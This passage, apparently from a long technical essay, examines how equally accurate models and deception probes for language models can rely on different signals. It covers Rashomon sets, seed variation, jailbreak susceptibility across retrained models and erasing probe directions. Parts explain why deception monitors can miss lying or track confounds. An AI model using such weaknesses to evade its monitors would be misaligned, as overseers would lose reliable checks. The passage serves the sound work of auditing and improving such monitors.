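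At the two tips of the ellipse, the weights are about (1.71, 0.29) and (0.29, 1.71). Shuffling *X*₁ adds 5.8 to the squared error of the first model and 0.18 to that of the second. Yet both models are within 0.01 of the best possible error, a gap equal to a quarter of one percent of the variance that the signals explain. Retraining without *X*₁ would raise the best possible error by only 0.02.

If the training data do not vary in some direction, they place no limit on the weights in that direction. This always happens with a probe that reads 4,000 numbers per token and learns from 1,000 activation vectors, because the data then have no variation in at least 3,000 directions. In practice, developers add a penalty on large weights, called regularization, which limits how much the weights can differ. In the two-signal case, adding 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the error reduces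 the largest difference from 1.41 to 0.43. The limit then comes partly from the developer's preference for small weights, which is not evidence about how the signals will behave later.

The ellipsoid is exact for linear models with squared error. Most linear probes use logistic regression, for which Dong and Rudin found no closed formula, so they approximate the set with an ellipsoid. They draw random weights around the best ones, discard those whose error is too high, fit an ellipsoid to the rest, and repeat until its boundary is stable.

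### What does COMPAS rely on?

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici applied model class reliance to COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the model because the company does not publish it, but scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. COMPAS does not take race as an input, though it could rely on other variables that carry the same information.

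The researchers used 3,373 of these defendants to build models that predict the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. The class consisted of flexible models that compare each defendant with 500 others. They divided the inputs into a group they called admissible (age, number of prior offenses and whether the current charge was a felony) and one they called inadmissible (race and sex). They set the tolerance at 10% of the error estimated by cross-validation and measured reliance as a ratio, where 1 means no reliance.

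| Measure | Race and sex | Age, priors and charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Error after retraining without the group, divided by original error | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% confidence interval for that range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The reference model barely used race and sex, and retraining without them reduced the error slightly. Neither result rules out a different good model that uses them heavily, but model class reliance limits how heavily. In this sample, shuffling race and sex can increase the error of a good model in the class by at most 56%. Every good model relied more on the admissible group than any good model relied on race and sex, although the confidence intervals overlap a little.

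Applying these limits to COMPAS itself required the researchers to assume that their class contained at least one good model that relied on each group of variables as much as COMPAS does. Outsiders cannot check this without access to COMPAS. The upper limit of 3.61 is also doubtful, because it was the highest value that any model in the class, however inaccurate, could reach under the researchers' restriction on the size of the weights. COMPAS could therefore rely more than that on age and criminal record. A model that relies little on race can also still use a proxy for it among the admissible variables. Arrest rates differ between racial groups for reasons other than crime, so the number of prior offenses can be both a reasonable predictor of risk and a proxy for race.

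### Which combinations of reliance are possible?

Separate intervals for each signal can also mislead because they don't show how reliance on one signal changes with reliance on another. In the *A* and *B* example, the table shows that reliance on *B* rises whenever reliance on *A* falls, but both intervals start at 0, which might suggest that a developer could avoid both signals. To keep this information, Dong and Rudin represent each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each signal. They call the collection of points a *variable importance cloud* and draw it two signals at a time. A boundary that slopes downward shows that models have to rely more on one signal if they rely less on the other.

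They applied this to 7,214 defendants from Broward County, but predicted whether a person reoffended within two years rather than the COMPAS score. Some good logistic regression models did not rely on race. Across the good models, the maximum reliance was about 1.13 for prior offenses and about 1.05 for race. Models near the maximum for prior offenses were below the maximum for race, and in models at the maximum for race, reliance on prior offenses was only between 1.025 and 1.075. Prior offenses and race could partly replace each other, but a model could rely less on prior offenses without relying more on age.

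Dong and Rudin present this as an answer to the news organization ProPublica, which had found a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. They are right that one such model does not support the conclusion, since another model could fit the scores equally well without using race. But their experiment shows only that race isn't needed to predict reoffending well, so COMPAS may still use it.

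A developer can also use the cloud to choose a detector. In a study of which drivers would accept a coupon for a coffee shop, Dong and Rudin distrusted the survey question on whether the driver had somewhere urgent to go. The ordinary logistic regression had a reliance of 1.10 on that answer. The good model that relied on it least had a reliance of 1.06, but it had about 3% more error and relied more on several other answers. Every good model relied on whether the driver ever drank coffee, with a reliance between 1.19 and 1.31.

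Their third experiment is the most similar to a probe. They ran 1,572 photographs of cats and dogs through VGG16, an image-recognition network, and trained logistic regressions on 61 of the 512 internal features it computed. These classifiers were right on about 74% of the training images. They sampled 417 models from the Rashomon set, sorted them into four groups by which features they relied on, and took one model from each group. For each of these four models, they then altered a photograph step by step to increase the model's confidence that it showed a dog. The overall changes were similar, but for two of the models a dog's head appeared in the air above the animal's body, and for the other two an eye appeared there. The four models had nearly the same accuracy and used the same set of internal features as input, but they responded to different details of the image.

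### How a different sample changes the set

All these results come from samples, and a new sample can change both the set and the interval. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* with 124 artificial examples whose labels followed a known rule. They resampled the examples with replacement to make 500 datasets, and computed the Rashomon set of small decision trees for each. The smallest set had ten trees and the largest more than ten thousand. For one variable that the rule used, one dataset gave an interval of −0.1 to 0.33, which suggests that good models can ignore the variable. Another dataset gave 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model needs it.

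Their remedy, the *Rashomon Importance Distribution*, combines the resampled datasets. For each dataset, the analyst finds all good models, measures how much each relies on the variable, and, for each possible level of reliance, records the share of models below it. Averaging these shares over the datasets gives a distribution instead of a single interval, and models that are good on many of the datasets count for more. In simulations, the ranges from this method contained the true model's reliance about 95% of the time, while each alternative the researchers tested had at least one variable for which it almost always missed.

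They then looked for genes that predict high HIV activity in infected cells. They estimated a 78.4% probability that reliance on a gene called LINC00486 was above zero. The ordinary model class reliance interval included zero in 96.2% of the resampled datasets, so the gene would have looked dispensable by that measure.

This probability does not apply directly to detectors, because it gives equal weight to every good model in the set for a resampled dataset, and training does not pick from that set at random. A developer's training procedure could nearly always return a type of model that is rare in the set. The distribution shows how common reliance is among the possible good models, so an auditor still has to test the detector in use.

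The auditor may also not have measured every relevant signal. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to this case. Suppose the language of a conversation matters but nobody recorded it. Within each language, the best possible model uses only the recorded signals. If each of these models also has an acceptable error on the whole dataset, a Rashomon set with a large enough tolerance contains them all. The auditor can then widen the interval to account for sampling error and differences between languages.

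The analyst cannot learn from the data how much the missing variable matters, and so has to estimate it. In tests on four partly artificial datasets, the method's intervals contained the true importance in more than the intended 80% of cases, but the researchers supplied the correct values of the quantities an analyst would have to estimate. With real credit data, they asked how large the effect of missing variables would have to be before a commercial risk score became dispensable. The best small decision tree had an error rate of 29%. Once they allowed models with error rates up to 32%, the set included one that did not rely on the score. The score had looked essential among the recorded variables, but a moderately informative new variable might replace it.

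### Detectors that disagree on individual cases

Equally accurate models can also give different verdicts on the same case, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures of it that Marx, Calmon and Ustun introduced in 2020. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least two good models disagree. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of verdicts that can change when a developer replaces one good model with another.

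Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy. If twenty detectors are each wrong on 5% of conversations, and no two are wrong on the same conversation, then any two disagree on 10% of conversations, so discrepancy is 10%. But on every conversation, one of the twenty disagrees with the rest, so ambiguity is 100%. If one detector flags a user's harmless request, the user could correctly object that another, equally accurate detector would have let it through.

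Detectors can differ in what they rely on without disagreeing on any case. All the detectors in the *A* and *B* example give the same verdict on every conversation in the data, so both measures of disagreement are zero, although reliance on *A* ranges from 0 to 2. An operator who finds that two such detectors always agree therefore cannot tell from this whether they use the same signal.

Apicella and colleagues also found that the number of good models does not reliably indicate how much they disagree. They trained neural networks in groups of 100 and varied one source of randomness at a time. Varying the initial weights often produced fewer networks within the tolerance but more disagreement among them than varying the order of the training data.

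### Which good model does a developer end up with?

The Rashomon set shows what is possible within a class of models, regardless of how the developer trains the model. Which member of the set the developer gets can depend on settings chosen without considering what the model would rely on. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumors from normal tissue by gene activity, one for each combination of 100 regularization strengths and 100 ways to split the patients into training and test groups.

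Mean accuracy was about 98.4%, and the most strongly and most weakly regularized models differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularized models and in none for weakly regularized models. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly regularized models and in 87 for weakly regularized models. The pattern repeated across splits, so it was not due to chance. The top-ranked genes changed gradually as the penalty on large weights changed.

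Bensmail also simulated the common precaution of training models with a range of penalties and averaging their explanations. The resulting list of 50 genes shared 41 with a single model. Which model that was depended mostly on the middle of the analyst's range, with a rank correlation of 0.92 over 350 simulated analysts. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 lists from a conventional range. In most cases, the averaged list also combined genes from both ends of the range more fully than any of the models did, so it described a model that did not exist. A linear probe is usually the same kind of model, and its developer also has to choose a penalty. An auditor who averages the ablation results of several probes could likewise end up with a description that fits none of them.

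### Where the theory stops

The width of the interval depends on the tolerance. In the linear case, the largest difference in response grows with the square root of the tolerance, so a tolerance 100 times smaller makes the difference ten times smaller. With *r* = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.0001, the largest difference falls from 1.41 to 0.14. For exact copies such as *A* and *B*, however, the range of reliance stays the same even at a tolerance of zero. No formula gives the right tolerance, but the test's precision is a guide. If a detector is right 95% of the time, its measured accuracy on a test of 1,000 conversations has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A tolerance much smaller than that would exclude detectors that are indistinguishable from the reference on that test.

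Which detectors count as equally accurate also depends on how error is measured. Detectors with the same average error or the same AUROC can catch different shares of cases at the threshold in use, so an operator who cares about that share should use it to define the set. The exact results for linear models would then not apply, because they depend on squared error.

As long as the reference model and the tolerance stay the same, a larger class of detectors can widen the interval but not narrow it. If the weights on *A* and *B* can go outside the range from 0 to 1, a detector with weights of 5 and −4 is still perfect, but shuffling *A* adds 50 to its error, and larger weights can raise that figure without limit. Changing the type of model can also change which signals matter more. In Dong and Rudin's data on reoffending, gender mattered less than age in logistic regressions and more than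 age in decision trees. A low maximum among linear probes is therefore weak evidence about a text classifier built from a language model.

If the class is too simple for the data, the interval can also miss the reliance of the true relationship. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici tested this by fitting straight-line models to increasingly curved data. Their intervals were two to four times as wide as those from a standard method, and they remained reliable under moderate curvature, where the standard method began to fail. Under stronger curvature both methods failed, and more data generally made this worse because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value.

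An analyst must widen the set to allow for sampling error, sometimes by a lot. Donnelly and colleagues prove how much to add to the tolerance so that the set computed from a sample very probably contains every truly good model. For a set of a million models, 95% confidence and 10,000 test examples, their formula adds about 2.9 percentage points of error, before any allowance for regularization. With 1,000 examples, it adds about 9 points. For a detector with an error rate of 5%, a set that wide would include many models that no operator would use.

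Finally, analysts can compute the complete set for only a few kinds of model. For linear models with squared error, they can efficiently find the lowest and highest reliance. They can also list all good decision trees of limited size, and they have approximations for a few other classes, including one special type of image network. They have no exact method for neural networks in general, so they can't compute the complete set for text classifiers, prompted language models, or probes that are neural networks.

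An auditor can train many networks, or search for an accurate one that relies on a signal as much or as little as possible. The true range of reliance across all equally accurate networks is at least as wide as the range among those the auditor finds. The auditor can therefore show that equally accurate detectors differ in what they rely on, but not that they all rely on the same signals. Even if a hundred retrained detectors depend heavily on one signal, an equally accurate detector that ignores it may exist.

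## Do equally accurate models behave differently when the data change?

Ordinary training might never produce many of the models in a Rashomon set, so an operator needs to know whether the models it does produce differ, and whether the differences show up in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) investigated this in image recognition, medicine and language in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that score about equally on held-out data from the same source as the training data. If those models behave differently on other data, the developer can't tell from the test scores how the model they trained will behave there.

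Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. The standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially:

*growth rate* = β − 1/*D*

Early case counts determine only this difference. Both β = 1.3 with *D* = 1 and β = 0.4 with *D* = 10 give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, so the two versions fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 3% of the population is infected at once in the first version and about 40% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model, the forecast depended on the value of *D* at which they happened to start the search.

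### Underspecification and structural failure

A model can also fail on new data because a misleading cue improves its accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so the most accurate model for that dataset has to use the marks. In practice, the network would be used on lesions that no doctor had marked yet. D'Amour and colleagues call this a *structural* failure, and every well-trained copy should have the same defect.

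If a problem is underspecified, some of the equally accurate models use the right signal, but the training procedure does not favor them. Separately trained copies of a model therefore fail to different degrees on the same new data. The remedy also depends on the type of cue, because removing a structural cue lowers accuracy on the original data, while removing a redundant one does not.

Deception probes could fail in either way. The instruction pairs leave the problem underspecified, because a probe can separate them by role or by intent. If annotators instead labelled transcripts as deceptive whenever the model talked openly about deceiving someone, a probe would have to track that talk to match the labels, and retraining it with a new seed would not help.

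D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by retraining a model several times and changing only something that should not matter. This is usually the *random seed*, a number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They confirm that the retrained models score about equally on held-out data, then compare them on *stress tests*, which measure behavior that the ordinary test does not cover. A stress test can score subgroups separately, use data from another source, or change one thing in an input and check whether the output changes.

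Researchers look for a spread in the copies' scores on the changed data that is large compared with the spread in their ordinary scores, or with the gaps between different types of model. This spread should be hard to predict from the ordinary scores, since otherwise the copies were not equally good to begin with. It should also reflect real differences between the copies rather than noise from a small test.

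Most of the apparent spread in error between training runs can be noise from the test set's limited size. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results for two sizes of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, each fine-tuned 1,000 times on the same small task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21 points. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation reflected real differences between runs.

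### Genes, images and hospital records

Interchangeable signals are common in genetics because people tend to inherit neighboring genetic variants together. Developers of genetic risk scores therefore group highly correlated variants and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. All did about equally well on British participants in a large medical database. Performance varied far more on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British, and the predictors' ranks in the two groups were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.135). Choosing variants by the standard rule gave a slightly better predictor than choosing them at random for the British participants, but not for the others. An ablation in the British data would have made most of these variants look dispensable, yet the choice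 between them affected how well the predictor worked for non-British participants.

The same can happen in neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues analyzed a simple network whose hidden-layer weights are random and whose training adjusts only the output weights. Two such networks with different random layers have practically the same error on ordinary data. But for either network, some small shift in the inputs triples its error and barely affects the other's. A stress test designed around one network can therefore miss the other's weakness.

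For larger networks, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from the same pretrained weights. The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which contains distorted versions of the usual test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

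| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. Random error on a test of 50,000 images would account for only about 0.2 points of that variation. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on distorted ones. Results on one distortion were also a poor guide to results on another, so a copy that passes one stress test may fail another. Pretraining BiT on a much larger collection of images made it more accurate but did not eliminate the variation between copies.

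The evidence from medical images is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a skin-condition classifier on different skin types. Accuracy seemed to vary more between copies on some skin types than overall, but only one type showed a difference that chance would rarely produce.

Their study of hospital records is the closest to an ablation audit. The model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network types, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure of how well a model picks out true cases. They suspected the model used the timing of blood tests, which partly reflects hospital routine. Doctors usually order a standard set of tests in the morning and extra ones for patients who need closer watching. To test this, the researchers shifted the recorded times in the test data and removed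 blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

The scores fell and varied more. Two versions that differed only in their seed were affected very differently, and most decisions that changed in one did not change in the other. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without timestamps was as accurate as the original on ordinary data. The timestamps therefore had no retraining importance, although finished models relied on timing to varying degrees. An auditor who tested only one finished model would not have known how much another might differ.

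### Language models that differ only in their seeds

For language models, D'Amour and colleagues measured reliance on one shortcut, gender stereotypes about jobs. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times per task. In one task, the model rates how similar two sentences are. For many professions, the researchers compared how similar the model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". They then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the actual share of women in each profession.

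This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 among models that were almost equally good at the task. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a similar range, from 0.31 to 0.55, across entirely different types of model. A model's accuracy did not reliably predict how much it used the stereotypes. The correlation depended on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. The pretraining seed mattered especially for pronouns, where models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations.

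McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) had reported a more extreme case a year earlier. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer. On ordinary test data, every copy's accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average.

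McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a test set for checking whether models use grammar or rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever the other contains all its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "the lawyer visited the doctor", but neither follows from the other. When the subject and object were swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The worst copies had apparently learned to rely entirely on word overlap.

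The copies differed clearly on only one of the six main categories in HANS, where word overlap gave the wrong answer and the words appeared in a different order or with others between them. Results on the other five were fairly consistent, so averaging over the whole test set would have hidden much of the difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that the copies that used the shortcut and those that used grammar lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them. This suggests that a little more training on the same data would not move a copy from one group to the other.

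Variation between seeds also makes ablation by retraining less precise. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out, subtracting one trained model's result from another's brings in the variance of retraining. Resampling the test items cannot reveal this variance, because it doesn't retrain either model. Suppose an auditor trains one ResNet-50 with a signal and one without it, and compares them on pixelated photographs. Even if the signal has no effect, the difference between their results has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points (2.4 × √2), so a drop of 3 points would be weak evidence that the signal matters. With ten networks on each side, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 1.1 points.

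### The monitored model varies too

The largest recent study of this kind, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), concerns monitored models rather than detectors. Chang, Kuo and colleagues took one-billion-parameter language models pretrained on 25 different data mixtures, with three seeds for each mixture. They gave every model the same safety post-training with two further seeds, which made 150 models. For each of about 3,200 prompts designed to get past safety training, they measured how often each model failed to refuse. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from sampling a limited number of answers.

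| How the two models are related | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same data, different pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Different data and pretraining seed | 0.779 |

A linear fit that predicts one model's rates from another's leaves a share of the variance unexplained, equal to one minus the squared correlation. This share is about 3% for two models from the same pretraining run and 34% for models from two different runs on the same data. Using different data as well raises it only to 39%. The three cases ranked in the same order for all 25 mixtures.

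When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with the same seed, the correlation was still only 0.844, so the seed was not the main cause. Runs with identical settings can produce different models because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences build up over a long training run.

Post-training seeds mattered much less here than fine-tuning seeds did for McCoy and colleagues, possibly because the safety training included many refusals of similar prompts, which left less of the models' behavior to chance. Chang and colleagues tested only models with up to one billion parameters, all with the same architecture and similar post-training. Still, a developer who pretrains a model again should not assume that the new model has the same weak points, or that an audit of a probe on the old model applies to a probe on the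 new one.

Some safety classifiers also seem stable. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a language model that flags unsafe prompts. Its developers trained it with three seeds on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three datasets. The standard deviations across seeds were generally low. This is some evidence against a large seed effect, but with only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be six times the measured one. An average over a whole test set can also hide large differences on a few kinds of example, as in HANS.

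Changing only the seed also produces just some of the possible models. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) treats each toxicity classifier trained with a new seed as a sample from the Rashomon set if it is accurate enough. D'Amour and colleagues expect that changing other arbitrary settings, such as batch size or learning rate, would reveal a far larger set.

### Does this apply to probes?

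Most of these results concern neural networks, where training can end in many different places. The usual linear probe is different. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard objective for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights:

*objective* = *average log loss* + α‖*w*‖²

The log loss is high when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label, ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has a single best solution. If two different lists of weights both reached the lowest value, the average of the two lists would reach an even lower one, which is impossible. This is because the log loss is convex, so the averaged list's log loss would be no higher than the mean of the two lists' log losses, and its penalty would be strictly lower than the mean of their penalties.

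A new seed can therefore change such a probe only if training stops before it reaches the optimum. But getting the same weights from ten seeds doesn't show that the data determine what the probe relies on, because the penalty picks the same member of the Rashomon set each time. In the random-layer network that D'Amour and colleagues analyzed, the output weights also have a single solution once the hidden layer is fixed, so all the variation comes from the hidden layer. The monitored model plays the role of that layer for a probe.

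The developer's other choices can still change the probe. Bensmail's results on gene activity showed this for the penalty, and *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tested several other choices by training over 2,000 probes. These probes predict whether a language model's answer is reliable, but developers build deception probes in the same way. A probe scores 1 if it ranks the answers as well as possible, 0 if it ranks them at random, and below 0 if it does worse than random.

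The probes compared below are small neural networks tested on question answering. Their training data came either from the same dataset or from a different task, summarization.

| What the probe reads | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the answer | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, average over the answer | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.09 |

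The average did much better than the last token under *distribution shift*, when the data met in use differ from the data used for training and testing, although the first column alone gives little reason to prefer it. Adding or removing layers in the probe had little effect on robustness. For linear probes, the fitting method mattered. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, gave 0.52 on the same dataset and 0.26 after the change of task. Computing the least-squares solution directly gave 0.39 and 0.05, and adding a penalty raised these only to 0.44 and 0.11. Gradient descent often stops before it reaches the exact solution, which can act like a penalty on large weights and may explain its advantage.

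Probes that are neural networks do depend on the random seed. Stacey and colleagues trained one with five seeds and tested it on a set of science questions. For a probe on the middle layer, the standard deviation of the scores across seeds was 0.03 when the training data came from the same dataset and 0.10 when they came from a different task. For a probe on the last layer, it rose from 0.03 to 0.18. One last-layer probe scored −0.33 after the change of task. Anyone who had trained only that probe would have concluded that the method did far worse than guessing, but the average over five seeds was −0.02, about as good as guessing. Averaging over three test sets reduced the standard deviations for the middle layer to 0.01 and 0.05.

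Rounding could also affect a finished probe, because activations vary slightly with how many requests the operator's hardware processes at once and how precisely it stores numbers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested this with 768 probes for film-review sentiment and spam. Changing these settings flipped only 0.076% of verdicts when the probes read the end of the prompt. When they read text that the model had generated, the flip rate was at most 0.15% where the tokens in the two runs matched and 12.9% where they differed.

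The rounding itself therefore had little effect on the probes. Their verdicts changed mostly because rounding had changed the words the model produced, so the probes were run on different text. With one common number format, two runs that differed only in batch size had diverged by the twentieth token in a quarter of cases. Khatri also found that changes in accuracy understated the number of flipped verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. The same can happen in an ablation, so an auditor should count changed verdicts as well as measure the change in accuracy.

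### Which of two confounded signals does a detector learn?

When a detector could use either of two signals to fit its training data, it may still be possible to predict which one it will use. Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, tested this with 37 features of text, including language, code, tone, harmfulness and lying. In one case, all the training passages were either Spanish code or English prose, so a classifier could separate them by language or by whether they contained code. The researchers then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English code. If it grouped Spanish prose with Spanish code, it had learned to separate passages by language.

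They ran 1,326 such contests and gave each feature a single *feature strength* score, much like a chess rating. The difference between two features' scores predicts which one wins and by how much. For pairs left out of the calculation, the scores predicted the winner 96.5% of the time for linear probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned classifiers. An AI system did most of the work and people only spot-checked the code, so the general pattern deserves more confidence than the exact figures.

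For probes that average the activations over a passage, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it moved that average. The penalty on large weights helps to explain why. Suppose signal *A* moves the activations by a distance *a* and signal *B* moves them by *b* in a perpendicular direction, and the two always agree in the training data. Of all the weights that give the same scores on these data, the smallest are proportional to *a* and *b*. Each signal's contribution to the score is its weight times its distance, so the share that comes from *A* is

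*w* = *a*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

This is the same *w* as in the earlier example with two detectors. If *A* moves the activations twice as far as *B* does, then *w* = 0.8, and the probe's output matches *A* whenever the two disagree. Neither the seed nor the developer's intention affects this.

That is a problem for safety probes, because lying, sycophancy and a model's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest features at every layer. Language was among the strongest, though less so in the middle layers. Making every sentence in a passage an egregious lie barely changed the probe's choice, so lying is not weak only because too little of the text is false.

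Fine-tuned classifiers often relied on different features than probes did, and their feature strengths correlated only weakly with those of probes. A probe has to use the activations as they are, while fine-tuning can change how the model computes them. Fine-tuning may also teach the model to detect a cue that appears in only a few places and would nearly disappear when averaged, although the researchers could not establish this. Which feature a fine-tuned classifier learned sometimes depended on which values occurred together. A classifier trained on confident, happy passages and hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained on confident, sad passages and hedged, happy ones learned confidence.

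When the prompt told the classifier which feature to use, fine-tuned classifiers usually shifted toward it. Probes that averaged over the passage hardly changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced its activations. In a model with 27 billion parameters, naming the feature helped fine-tuned classifiers even with lying. A developer who cannot separate two signals in the training data may therefore have a better chance of steering toward the right one with a fine-tuned classifier than with a probe.

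## How many directions inside a language model carry the same label?

A linear probe reads a single direction in activation space, so an auditor can remove exactly what it reads by erasing that direction from every activation vector. The auditor then trains a new probe on what remains. If the new probe works nearly as well, the auditor can erase its direction too, and continue until no probe does better than chance. Researchers have used the number of rounds to estimate how many directions represent deception, but that number depends heavily on how they choose each direction.

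### Iterative nullspace projection

To erase a direction *w* of length 1 from an activation vector *x*, the auditor subtracts the part of *x* that lies along it:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *w*)*w*

Here *x* · *w* is the sum of the products of matching entries. For *x* = (2, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), the sum is 2, so *x*′ = (0.8, −0.6). A probe with its weights along *w* gives every input the same score, because *x*′ · *w* is always zero. This operation is called a *projection*, and it leaves the part of *x* at right angles to *w* unchanged.

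In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) built an algorithm called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict a label, projects out the classifier's direction, trains another classifier on the projected data, and repeats. Each new direction is at right angles to all earlier ones because the projected data no longer vary along those. With a two-way label, each round removes one dimension.

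Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to remove gender from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language systems. At first, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly, but after 35 rounds of removal its accuracy was 49.3%. They concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions carry gender.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) applied INLP to deception. They had each model argue for a correct or an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as philosophy and marketing. They filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions, then trained logistic regressions on the activations at the last token to tell arguments for correct answers from arguments for incorrect ones. Four of their six models were Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The other two, with 1.5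 and 7 billion, were versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step.

The probes' accuracy was close to chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter models, reached 70 to 80% on the larger chat models and passed 90% on the larger reasoning model. INLP found about 20 directions that predicted deception in the 3-billion-parameter model, and nearly 100 in the 14-billion-parameter model and the larger reasoning model.

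If this holds for a deployed probe, its direction has a retraining importance close to zero, so an auditor learns very little from erasing it and retraining. Testing the old probe without retraining doesn't help either, because erasing a probe's own direction always reduces it to a constant score. The auditor would get the same two results whether the direction tracked intent, wording or argument length.

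### Do the later directions track deception?

Boxo and colleagues ran INLP to check that their probes detect deception and not merely something correlated with it. Finding many directions can't establish this, because incorrect arguments may also differ from correct ones in style or confidence, and later probes can use each of those differences. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception. Their main text also reports no run with shuffled labels, which would have shown how much accuracy probes can get from fitting noise.

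Even the first direction can include such differences. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a case that should favor a clean probe. The concept's features predict its label perfectly, and all other features are stored in separate coordinates. The probe is trained to find the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples. If another feature agrees with the label on those few examples, giving it a little weight widens the margin, so the probe uses it even though this cannot improve accuracy.

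The probe's direction is then slightly tilted. Projecting it out removes some of the other feature and leaves some of the concept behind, mixed with what remains of the other feature. Later rounds target the remaining concept and damage the other feature further. Kumar and colleagues prove that enough rounds can erase all the information in the activations. In their experiments on real and synthetic data, as the correlation between a classifier's main task and the concept increased, INLP removed more of the features needed for that task, until the classifier was guessing.

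In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) applied INLP to deception probes on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained the probes on a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC at a layer about 20% of the way through the model, then at one about 66% through.

| Kind of lie in the test | Ordinary probe | With INLP |
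|---|---|---|
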